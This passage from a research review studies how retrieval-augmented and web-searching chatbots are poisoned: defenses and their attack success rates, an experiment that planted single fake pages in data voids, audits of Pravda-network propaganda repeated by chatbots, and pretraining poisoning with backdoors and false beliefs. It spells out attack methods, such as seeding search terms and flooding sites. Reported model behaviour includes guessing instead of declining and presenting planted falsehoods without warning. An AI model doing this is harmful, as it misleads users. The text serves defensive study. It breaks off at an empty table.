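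The two studies found opposite effects from consulting memory. Without an attack, adding the memory stage to Zhou and colleagues' clustering stage raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 65% to 82%. When Li and colleagues added the memory stage, accuracy fell from 29.9% to 21.7%. Under attack, the stage lowered ASR in their test, but it also lowered the share of right answers from 18.7% to 16.7%. These results would make sense if memory corrects bad documents when the model knows the subject well but overrides good ones when it doesn't. The experiments differ in too many ways to prove that explanation.

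Zhou and colleagues also tested TrustRAG on RAMDocs, a set of questions with conflicting documents, where closed-book accuracy was only 5.8%. With Llama-3.3-70B, TrustRAG scored 39.6% and ordinary RAG scored 32.6%. So the defense can help modestly even when the model can answer few questions from memory, but the paper gives no attack success rate for this test.

Tan and colleagues, who designed PRA-RAG, argue that Astute RAG and TrustRAG are unreliable when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. They reran both, with GPT-4o judging the answers. Without an attack, TrustRAG scored 65% on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, compared with 61% for ordinary RAG. With Vicuna-7B, it scored 51%, compared with 67% for ordinary RAG. They did not report closed-book accuracy or separate known questions from unknown ones, so their results do not test whether missing knowledge makes the defenses unreliable.

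Across the three papers, TrustRAG's accuracy on Natural Questions without an attack ranges from 22% to 86%, so a single published figure is weak evidence of how the defense would perform with another model and another set of users. Results would be much easier to compare if researchers reported closed-book accuracy and gave separate ASRs for questions the model can and cannot answer from memory.

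Li and colleagues partly do this. On HotpotQA, they report ASR for all exposed questions and for those the model answered incorrectly without documents:

| Defense | All exposed questions | Questions the model does not know |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 75.6% |
| RobustRAG's voting rule | 75.1% | 76.2% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage only | 42.9% | 40.4% |
| CoordGuard, always filtering | 30.9% | 24.2% |

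Gaps in the model's knowledge do not weaken every defense. TrustRAG's clustering stage and CoordGuard, which do not rely on what the model knows, worked at least as well on questions the model could not answer from memory as on those it could.

### When the model guesses

Memory-based defenses work best if a model that doesn't know the answer admits it. TrustRAG and Astute RAG both prompt the model to do so, but models differ greatly in how often they guess instead. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). In October, the firm had measured 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

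Suppose two models each know the answers to 40 of 100 questions. On the other 60, a model with the 59% rate answers about 35 incorrectly and declines 25, while a model with the 4% rate answers about two incorrectly and declines 58. A defense that consults the first model gets 75 answers from memory, and nearly half are wrong. If it consults the second, it gets 42 answers, and about one in twenty is wrong. The 59% and 4% rates come from a test of factual knowledge, not from a RAG defense, whose instructions might make a model more willing to decline.

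A guess can do the same harm as a wrong memory. It can lead the defense to reject a genuine page, or it can match the planted answer by chance and seem to confirm it.

Such matches are not rare in Li and colleagues' data. With no documents, Qwen2.5-7B gave the attacker's target answer in 13.8% of cases, almost as often as it gave the right one. This is probably because the same model had proposed the target answers. A real attacker could get a similar effect by asking a publicly available model the question and planting the wrong answer it gives most often.

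A system could avoid these problems if it used memory only for questions the model can answer correctly without retrieval. Li and colleagues first tested an ideal version that used the correct answers to identify those questions. It answered them, 15.6% of the total, from memory and left the rest to CoordGuard. Under attack, it answered 28.2% of questions correctly, compared with 21.6% for CoordGuard alone. Even with perfect identification, the gain was only 6.6 points because the model could answer so few questions from memory.

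The experiment then tested two signals that a deployed system could use: the average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, and how often five sampled answers agreed. Accuracy rose only to 21.8% and 21.9%, respectively. The model assigned lower probabilities to its answers on questions it could answer from memory than on those it could not, the reverse of what a useful signal would show. Agreement was more informative. On average, 89% of the sampled answers matched the most common one when the model could answer from memory, against 67% when it could not, but this still left too many confident mistakes. Larger models may be better at identifying which questions they can answer from memory, but this experiment did not include any.

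### Data voids

Correct pages can outweigh a planted one even when the model cannot answer from memory. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, adding five correct texts per question cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 11%. This protection is unavailable in a data void, where such texts do not exist.

Golebiewski and boyd described five kinds of data void in a 2019 report on search engines. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, summarize them with these examples:

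- **Breaking news.** People search for an event before reliable reports exist. After the mass shooting in Sutherland Springs in November 2017, false claims blaming Antifa and other left-wing groups went online before official information did, and searches for the town's name returned them.
- **Strategic new terms.** Manipulators invent a phrase, publish pages about it and encourage people to look it up. Some did this with "crisis actors" after mass shootings.
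- **Outdated terms.** Reliable authors stop using a term while people still search for it. Much of the newer content about "social justice" came from opponents who used the term as an insult.
- **Fragmented concepts.** Different words for the same subject lead to different pages. In 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned separate sets of results about one scandal.
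- **Problematic queries.** Reliable sources rarely address a question in the form that conspiracy theorists use. Searches asking whether the Holocaust happened have returned pages by Holocaust deniers.

In a data void, the defenses in earlier sections lose most of the evidence they use. The model has little or no prior knowledge of the subject, there may be no legitimate pages to outvote a planted one, and a similarity filter can't detect a single planted page because it looks for groups of similar pages.

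The attacker has to get people to ask about something invented by name. For example, someone might ask about a made-up supplement after seeing it praised in a parents' forum. Someone who asks more generally which supplements are safe for children will find plenty of reliable pages.

### One planted page for each of 56 voids

Guerra and colleagues tested such attacks on real search assistants. Two of the researchers drafted 90 false claims across the five kinds of void and five subject areas: business, health, law, politics and technology. Their colleagues kept 56, rejecting claims that were potentially harmful, did not fit the intended kind of void or already had substantial coverage. As part of this check, they asked ChatGPT for everything it could find on each claim's subject.

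For each claim, ChatGPT wrote one web page of 700 to 1,000 words in the style of a real publication. Each page contained several distinctive invented details, such as a fictional study or professor, so that the researchers could recognize its content in an answer even if the answer didn't link to the page.

The researchers published the pages at three levels of visibility. Twenty went on a website more than six years old, which Google indexed automatically. Another 21 went on new websites that they submitted to Google by hand. The remaining 15 went on new websites that they left for search engines to discover.

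The researchers then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, all with web search, about all 56 claims. Each question had a neutral, an excited and a skeptical version, for 504 responses in total. They collected the responses 25 days after publishing the pages, once daily results had become fairly stable. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

Before publishing anything, they had asked ChatGPT 23 of the neutral questions. It denied the claim in 17 cases and related it to an existing concept in the other six. Three of those six answers also contained unsupported statements.

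Because the experiment put false information on the public web, the researchers took several precautions. They invented the people and organizations on the pages, avoided medical advice that a reader could act on, and rejected conspiracy theories that overlapped with harmful existing ones, such as claims about vaccines. They tied the breaking-news claims to exhibitions and conferences instead of disasters, except for one that paired a mention of the Epstein case with a nonsensical claim about acrylic nails. They did not promote the pages, and they took them down afterward. They also stopped OpenAI from using their ChatGPT conversations for training, but that setting did not cover the pages, which they had left open to AI companies' crawlers, so copies may survive elsewhere.

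### What the assistants did with the pages

Planted content appeared in 156 of the 504 responses, or 31%. In 144 of these, the assistant cited the page for information in its answer. In five it used the content without linking to the page, and in seven it listed the page as a source without using its content. Leaving out the low-visibility pages, which never appeared, raises the rate to 42.3%.

Visibility had the largest effect:

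| Visibility of the page | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (20 voids) | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| Medium (21 voids) | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| Low (15 voids) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros probably mean that search engines had not found the pages, not that the assistants judged them untrustworthy. The high and medium levels differ in site age, links from other sites and indexing, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

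Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the assistants overall. Their statistical tests rule out any assistant having double or half the average odds of showing planted content. In the table, however, Gemini showed planted content from the established site about twice as often as ChatGPT did, and content from the new, manually submitted sites only a third as often. Their statistical model assumes that visibility affects all three assistants equally, so it could not detect this pattern. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only about 20 voids at each visibility level.

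The researchers also varied the design of the pages. In a preliminary study using difficult questions designed to make models search the web, ChatGPT was more likely to retrieve and cite pages with technical terms, statistics and references to other sources. The researchers gave 46 of the planted pages these features, along with a summary and safety notes, and left them out of the other ten. These additions had no detectable effect, although with only ten plain pages the experiment could have missed a modest one. Design may matter less when a page is the only one on its subject, because it doesn't have to compete with better-designed pages.

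Results also varied by kind of void. Adding up the results for the individual voids gives these rates:

| Kind of void | Example of a planted claim | Responses with planted content |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red | 49% |
| Strategic new terms | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" are spaces with no sensors or tracking | 33% |
| Outdated terms | "Heart balm actions" now protect the emotional security of pregnant women | 29% |
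| Fragmented concepts | "Dual-proof login" is a form of two-step verification | 27% |
| Problematic queries | Governments use 5G towers to move people to rural areas | 19% |

The kinds of question had different mixes of visibility levels, but Guerra and colleagues found the same extremes after adjusting for this. Breaking news may benefit because search engines favor recent pages. Questions that sound like conspiracy theories may make the assistants more cautious. The experiment did not test either explanation.

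Results varied even more between individual voids. Planted content appeared in at least one of the nine responses for 33 of the 56 voids. It appeared in all nine for only one void, which concerned a claim that green jackets at an AI summit were political branding. An attacker who prepares several claims and keeps the one that works would therefore do better than the 31% average suggests.

### Skeptical questions and warnings

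Asking skeptically did little to keep planted content out of the answers, but it made warnings more common. Guerra and colleagues counted a warning when the assistant expressed doubt about the planted information, for instance by calling it unverified. Of the 149 responses that cited or used planted content, 40 (26.8%) contained a warning.

| Tone of the question | Planted content appeared | Share of cited or used content with a warning | Planted content used or cited without a warning |
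|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Neutral | 31% | 16% | 25% |
| Skeptical | 28% | 41% | 15% |

The differences in the first column are small enough to be due to chance. Guerra and colleagues conclude that users could not reliably protect themselves by changing their tone or their assistant. The last column, calculated from their counts as a share of all responses, is somewhat more encouraging. Skeptical users received planted information without a warning in 15% of responses, compared with 25% for neutral users. But tone is a weak defense, because people whom an attacker has persuaded to look something up may not be skeptical.

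Adding two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question raised the success rate from 31% to 39%. An attacker could exploit this by giving people more of the page's terms to search for.

### What success means in this experiment

Guerra and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained planted content or a link to it, even if the response cited the page and said no other source supported the claim. The experiment did not measure whether the assistant endorsed the claim, and it had no human participants whose beliefs could change. The 31% is therefore not comparable with the attack success rates in laboratory experiments, which count only responses that give the attacker's target answer.

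Not every successful attack is clearly a mistake by the assistant. Someone who asks about an obscure subject usually wants the assistant to find the one page that discusses it. If the page about red aircraft had been a genuine report, citing it would have been right. The failure is clearer in the 109 responses, about 22% of the total, that presented fabricated information from a single page without expressing doubt.

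The experiment also had no comparison group of well-documented subjects. Guerra and colleagues explain that such a comparison would need different topics, which vary in difficulty, and could spread falsehoods about matters people care about. The results show that one page can be enough when little else has been written about a subject, but they do not measure how much safer well-documented subjects are.

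The rate could be higher in a real campaign, because the researchers planted only one page per claim. Several pages on different sites would be easier to find and could appear to confirm one another. When chatbots repeat propaganda, audits must also consider whether a data void or a flood of planted pages caused the repetition.

### The cost of refusing and warning

When a model doesn't know the answer, the simplest response is to decline. Before the planted pages went online, ChatGPT mostly denied the false claims, so it could respond sensibly when it found nothing, but deciding how to respond is harder when it finds one page.

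A system should not refuse merely because the model cannot answer from memory. In the experiment by Li et al., such a rule would have limited correct answers to 15.5% of questions, less than half of what the system achieved with clean documents. On the TrustRAG version of Natural Questions, the same rule would have lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only about one point, because the model could already produce from memory nearly every answer that retrieval could supply. A test with mostly familiar questions can therefore understate how much refusal reduces accuracy. Zhou et al. and Tan et al. both define a good defense as one that minimizes ASR while keeping accuracy above a chosen minimum. This rules out a system that refuses everything, but an average over mostly familiar questions can still hide the loss on obscure ones.

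Requiring two independent sources would be more selective. It would have stopped an assistant from repeating a claim found only on one of Guerra and colleagues' pages. But the assistant would also have to withhold the opening date of the Varnholt Bridge if a local historian had written the only page about it. The rule would most hurt people asking about small places, rare diseases, new research and other subjects with few sources. An attacker could respond by publishing a second page under another name.

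A warning does less harm than withholding the answer, because the user still gets the information. It can also restore clues that a written answer hides. On an ordinary results page, a user can see when the only results are an unknown blog and a forum. An assistant could state that its answer comes from one page, published last month, and that it found no other source. Guerra and colleagues recommend such signals, provided that the warnings do not discredit legitimate but little-known material.

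The drawback of warning users about thinly supported answers is that most of these answers probably come from honest pages. Suppose 1,000 answers a day each rest on a single page, and attackers planted ten of those pages. Warning about all 1,000 would cover every attack, but 990 of the warnings would concern honest pages, and users might learn to ignore them. Guerra and colleagues cite earlier research in which generic warnings lost their effect for this reason. Users who heed the warnings may also reject good information, much as the models in Kanaan and colleagues' experiment acted less often on genuine notices after a warning about misinformation.

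Warning only about suspicious websites would reduce false alarms but miss the most effective pages in this experiment. The established site accounted for 101 of the 156 successes, so a rule that flagged only new websites would have missed nearly two thirds of them.

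## Audits of deployed chatbots and propaganda networks

Guerra and colleagues planted pages about obscure subjects, and they knew what each page claimed and how little else people had written about its subject. Real propaganda campaigns publish false pages on a far larger scale, and several groups have audited chatbots to see whether they repeat the false claims. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites. Researchers disagree about why chatbots sometimes repeat its claims. Some stress the large number of articles it publishes, and others stress the lack of reliable pages on the same subjects.

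### Audits from 2026

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published by the Global Disinformation Index in October 2026, reports the highest recent rates. The questions were about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%.

Many of the answers that repeated a claim did not endorse it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of these answers, or about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral did so in 48%, or about 34% of all its answers. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defense Ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral answered the same question eight times, in one case saying it had found no evidence of a capture and in another stating the capture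 as fact.

Chatbots did much better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), debunking false claims about three quarters of the time on average. In July, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked six chatbots about 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. It asked two questions in English about each claim. One was neutral, and the other assumed the claim was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened correctly, analyzed the premise or the sources accurately and reached the right conclusion.

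The first page of ordinary search results left the claims unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries that appear above search results did so most often. Google objected that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use.

NewsGuard also regularly audits how often chatbots repeat false claims in the news, whatever the source of the claims. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated such claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives rates of 18% for August 2024 and 35% for August 2025. Part of that rise came from chatbots answering more questions. Refusals fell from 31% to zero over the same year, according to NewsGuard figures quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Among the questions that chatbots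 answered, the rate therefore rose from about 26% to 35%.

The British think tank Demos studied one sanctioned Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. According to Euronews (2026), the researchers took 50 narratives from ten of its articles. Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of 3,000 responses from five models served the operation's aim. Another 30.9% discussed its claims without identifying the source as sanctioned or illegitimate. The responses cited 437 different links across related sites, so material from one source appeared to come from many. A defense that counts agreeing pages could wrongly treat these sites as independent confirmation.

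flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post, accepts that chatbots play along with leading questions about invented stories roughly one time in six, but not that this proves Russia rigged the sites for AI models. Miller's evidence of design includes the finding that 98% of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. An ordinary publisher who wants search traffic might choose the same setting.

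### The Pravda network and the case for flooding

The network began in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and has since targeted 49 countries in dozens of languages. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that the network republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produces none of its own. The French agency Viginum says that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, manages the network's sites.

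American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) examined 108 of the network's new domains and subdomains and concluded that the network appeared to be set up to flood language models. The group calls this "LLM grooming", meaning deliberately making models more likely to reproduce a certain narrative or worldview. According to The Daily Declaration (2025), the group estimated the output at more than 10,000 articles a day, or 3.6 million a year, and thought this was probably too low. Few people seem to read the articles; The Decoder cites traffic data showing fewer than 1,000 daily visitors to one of the sites. The operators also try to make the network rank as authoritative in search systems. According to Riddle, Viginum documented the systematic insertion of links to the network into Wikipedia articles.

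More direct evidence of intent to influence chatbots comes from elsewhere in Russia's propaganda effort. In January 2025, the Moscow-based propagandist John Mark Dougan told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor. The agency planned Wikipedia-like sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 web pages for Germany. It built at least three of the Wikipedia-like sites before a hosting company blocked them. These plans show that such campaigns are meant to influence chatbots, but not that they succeed.

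The main evidence of success is a NewsGuard audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). NewsGuard questioned ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the claims 33.55% of the time and gave no response 18.22% of the time, according to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*. They refuted the claims the rest of the time, about 48%.

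Sadeghi and Blachez attribute these failures to the network flooding search results and web crawlers. A repetition rate alone cannot establish that. To show that volume matters, an audit would have to compare claims the network published many times with claims it published only a few times.

### The case for data voids

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) challenged the flooding account in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 English questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. This produced 416 answers. Every prompt asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources.

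Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, 28 of them from Copilot and six from Grok-2. Four of these used the site to support the claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, but about a third presented the site as one side of conflicting reports.

The citations depended heavily on the question:

| Kind of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
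|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered claims (3 questions) | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's claims (5) | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Claims closely matching Pravda stories (5) | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian missile? | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations for all kinds of questions. The citations appeared only for obscure claims, so the researchers conclude that the chatbots used these sites because better sources were lacking. They add that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material regardless of how well the Western press covers the subject.

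The results fit the data void explanation, but they do not rule out flooding. Flooding should work best where few honest pages compete with the planted ones, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. A network that republishes everything will also fill many voids without targeting them. The contrast with well-covered subjects rests on only three questions, though the researchers asked each one 32 times.

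A later audit, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), also found few links to the Pravda network. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue put 300 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of the responses, but only two links led to Pravda. Since Pravda republishes state media, the chatbots may still have picked up the same claims from the original outlets.

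### How far the two accounts conflict

NewsGuard accepts much of the argument about data voids. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) writes that chatbots do well on heavily covered events. When NewsGuard asked about the Bucha massacre, every chatbot except DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity. The chatbots did worse on Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot whom Russian state media invented and reported killed in Ukraine. Almost the only other pages online under that name were about an obscure 19th-century immigrant, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact.

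The Hansen story involved both a data void and a campaign to fill it. Sadeghi argues that once a false story has spread through dozens of sites, chatbots are almost certain to repeat it. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the false claims and cited other Russian propaganda outlets instead.

GDI's test of a blocklist had a similar result. Excluding 191 sites from Claude's searches reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other, and the sample is too small to show an effect either way.

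The two sides largely agree on where chatbots are vulnerable, but they dispute whether publishing millions of articles achieves more than publishing a few. Guerra and colleagues' experiment, with one planted page per claim, suggests that a few may be enough.

### Why the rates differ so much

The audits asked different questions and counted different things:

| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Rate |
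|---|---|---|---|
| GDI | Claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, even with a caveat | 70% and 71% |
| NPR | State-spread claims that NewsGuard had fact-checked | Did not fully debunk the claim | About 25% |
| Miller | Claims by one sanctioned operation | Served the operation's aim | 16.6% |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Claims spread by the Pravda network | Repeated the claim | 33.55% |
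| Maristany de las Casas | Broad questions about the war in Ukraine | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Ten obscure and three well-known claims | Supported the claim | 5% |

Obscure subjects help explain GDI's high figure, but they cannot explain why Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate than NewsGuard. Ten of their 13 questions were also about obscure subjects, and five came from NewsGuard's report. Even if all 21 supporting answers had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the rate for those questions would have been only 13%.

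Prompt wording probably explains some of the remaining difference. Alyukov and colleagues asked direct yes-or-no questions, and they criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of responses to neutral questions, 18% of responses to questions that leaned toward a pro-Russian view, and 24% of responses to requests that demanded evidence for such a view.

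Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring scheme, and that it mixed claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged. NewsGuard's June 2024 audit of a different Russian operation gives a rough idea of how much this mixing matters. In figures reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 152 of 570 answers stated the falsehood outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. Excluding the answers with disclaimers lowers NewsGuard's published rate from 31.75% to 26.7%. If the 2025 audit had a similar mix, counting such answers explains only a small part of the gap.

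The choice of chatbots may matter more. NewsGuard tested six products that Alyukov and colleagues did not, including You.com's assistant and Mistral's Le Chat. Their audit also took place nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its findings, which gave companies time to correct answers to the publicized claims. Companies do make such corrections; Bing stopped producing AI summaries for failed queries after NPR shared them with Microsoft. A repeat audit with the same questions can therefore show an improvement that does not extend to new claims.

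### What would separate flooding from voids

Comparing claims that have the same amount of reliable coverage but different numbers of planted pages would show whether volume matters. If it does, chatbots should repeat a claim with 100 copies online more often than a similar claim with two, even when several reliable pages contradict both. If the problem is instead a lack of reliable coverage, extra copies should make little difference, and chatbots should repeat the claim much less often once a few reliable pages appear.

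Auditors could use the network's own translations to separate the effect of having many planted pages about a claim from the effect of having few reliable ones, because the number of each varies by language. Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Those languages have relatively few reliable pages, but the network also publishes in many languages, so either cause could explain the result until someone counts both kinds of page. NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Because the two conditions occurred together, that finding doesn't separate their effects either.

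An audit of this kind would need to record every page the search returned, because an answer's citations may not include them all. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes searched the web without citing sources, so GDI's researchers had to work out the sources from the text of the answers.

### Whether the claim came from retrieval or training

A cited link shows that the chatbot found a page, but the model may also have learned the claim in training. An answer without a link could come from either search or training. Asking the same question with web search turned off would help distinguish the two, but the audits described here mostly tested chatbots as ordinary users encounter them.

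Correct answers are just as hard to trace to a cause. The product may have blocked the propaganda site or ranked it low, the search may have returned a fact-check, or the model may have rejected the claim based on its prior knowledge. An audit of outputs cannot show which of these happened, or whether the product uses any of the defenses researchers have tested in the laboratory.

There is some evidence that Pravda articles could reach training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive contained about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That number is tiny compared with the roughly two billion items in each monthly release, but the pages could matter more for subjects that few others discuss.

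A page's presence in the archive does not prove that a model learned from it. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an archived article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. The same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab could not meaningfully test Pravda, because the network published most of its articles after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

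Developers may also remove such pages before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering out domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network. Its developers knew of no earlier model trained with this kind of filter. Outsiders do not know whether most commercial chatbots had the articles in their training data or what effect the articles had.

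## Training runs that plant false claims

Researchers can measure how a false claim affects a model by training one model on text that contains the claim and another on text without it, then comparing their answers. Audits of finished chatbots cannot show this effect. Such experiments show that repeated false statements can replace correct answers, even to questions as easy as the capital of France. The number of false statements needed seems to depend largely on how much true text about the same fact the training data also contains.

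### How a repeated claim becomes the prior

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts a language model's weights to make each next token in a huge amount of text more probable. Every document that gives 1958 as the year the Varnholt Bridge opened makes the model slightly more likely to continue "The Varnholt Bridge opened in" with 1958, and every document that gives 1931 does the same for 1931.

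Suppose that phrase appears 100 times in the training data, followed by 1958 in 70 cases and 1931 in 30. The probabilities that best fit these data are 70% for 1958 and 30% for 1931. If the model always writes its most probable answer, it will write 1958 every time. A false claim can therefore determine every answer even though true statements remain in the data. Real training is less tidy, because wording varies and the order of the documents matters.

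In many studies of poisoned training data, the attacker plants a backdoor instead of a false fact. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the prompt contains a trigger, usually an odd phrase that the attacker chose. A false fact needs no trigger because the model draws on what it learned about the bridge whenever someone asks about it. The error therefore reaches everyone who asks, including people who know the right date and might report it.

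### False beliefs that survive alignment

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison language models during pretraining and check which effects remained after the models were trained as chatbots. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Three of their four attacks were backdoors, and the fourth, which they call belief manipulation, had no trigger.

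For that attack, the researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. The planted documents were short dialogues in which a user asked about a comparison and an assistant always gave the attacker's answer. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each comparison. The researchers used 40 of each set in the training data and kept 10 for testing.

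To measure belief, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to two prepared responses to each test question, one for each side. The attack succeeded if the attacker's response was more probable. This test measures a preference between two given responses, which can differ from what the model would write. In a published sample, though, the 7-billion-parameter model did write that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and it gave false areas for both.

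The researchers then aligned the models by training them first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse responses. The poisoned models still favored the attacker's side more often than unpoisoned ones did, for both products and facts, though the researchers show the size of this effect only in charts. Two of the backdoors also survived, but one meant to make the model give harmful answers did not. It is not very surprising that the false facts survived, since general conversations about other subjects do little to correct what a model has learned about Mont Blanc.

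Here, 0.1% of the training data was 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if the researchers divided them evenly. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts only for the simplest backdoor, which makes the model write gibberish. That attack still worked at 0.001%, but planting false beliefs might take more.

### Graded mixtures of true and false statements

Developers also update models through continual pretraining, which means training them further on newer text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested how the proportion of false statements in such an update affects the model's answers. They paired each of 52 facts, mostly general knowledge, with a plausible wrong answer, then wrote both versions in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news stories and forum posts.

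They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about these facts and nothing else. These were the shares of answers that gave the planted falsehood:

| False statements in the training text | Answers giving the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives the 55% figure for mixtures from 50% upward, but the detailed results reach it only at 90% and above. Usually, between a quarter and a third of answers were ambiguous, whatever the mixture. More false text therefore mainly replaced right answers with wrong ones, rather than making more answers ambiguous.

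Churina and colleagues also measured preference directly, as

log p(correct answer) − log p(false answer),

where p is the probability the model gives each answer. A negative value means that the model favors the falsehood. Individual facts often stayed stable for a long time and then flipped abruptly. When all the statements were false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or at most about a million tokens.

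The researchers partly reversed the change with activation patching. They ran the same question through a clean version of the model and a poisoned one, copied the clean model's internal values at one layer into the poisoned model, and let the poisoned model finish processing the question. This restored the preference for the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases. Patching worked best near the last layers and less well when the false preference was strong.

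Patching helps researchers study the damage, but it isn't a practical repair, since a developer who has a clean model could use that model instead. The late-layer result is also less informative than it may seem. The clean model has nearly finished computing its answer by those layers, so copying its values is close to copying the answer.

This training also did wider damage that a developer would probably notice. Scores on a common-sense test fell sharply, and heavily trained models began to repeat themselves. Earlier in training, however, the models could generate fluent justifications for the false facts, including one model's explanation that helium has atomic number 4 because its nucleus contains four protons.

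### False capitals in direct answers and in decisions

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested an update that added false statements while leaving the true ones in place. The update covered 43 countries and included 465 true statements about each one's capital. For 11 of the countries, it also included statements naming a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A control model received the same number of extra true statements instead, so any difference between the two models came from the false content and not from additional training.

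The direct test compared the model's scores for the true and false capitals as completions of an unfinished sentence. After training on 500 false statements per country, two small Qwen2.5 models scored the false capital higher in 54.5% of cases, and after 1,000 they did so in every case. Six other models, with 3 to 48 billion parameters, scored it higher in 95.8% to 99.6% of cases after 1,000 statements.

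Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether the false belief affected decisions. In their game, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions about a country's capital, such as whether it is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks whichever of eight cities on a board best fits the answers, even if one of them is wrong. The training text contained no examples of the game.

The table gives results for five of the eight models after 1,000 statements per country. "Control" means the model trained on true statements.

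| Model | False capital in direct test | False capital in game, control | False capital in game, poisoned | Game accuracy, control | Game accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
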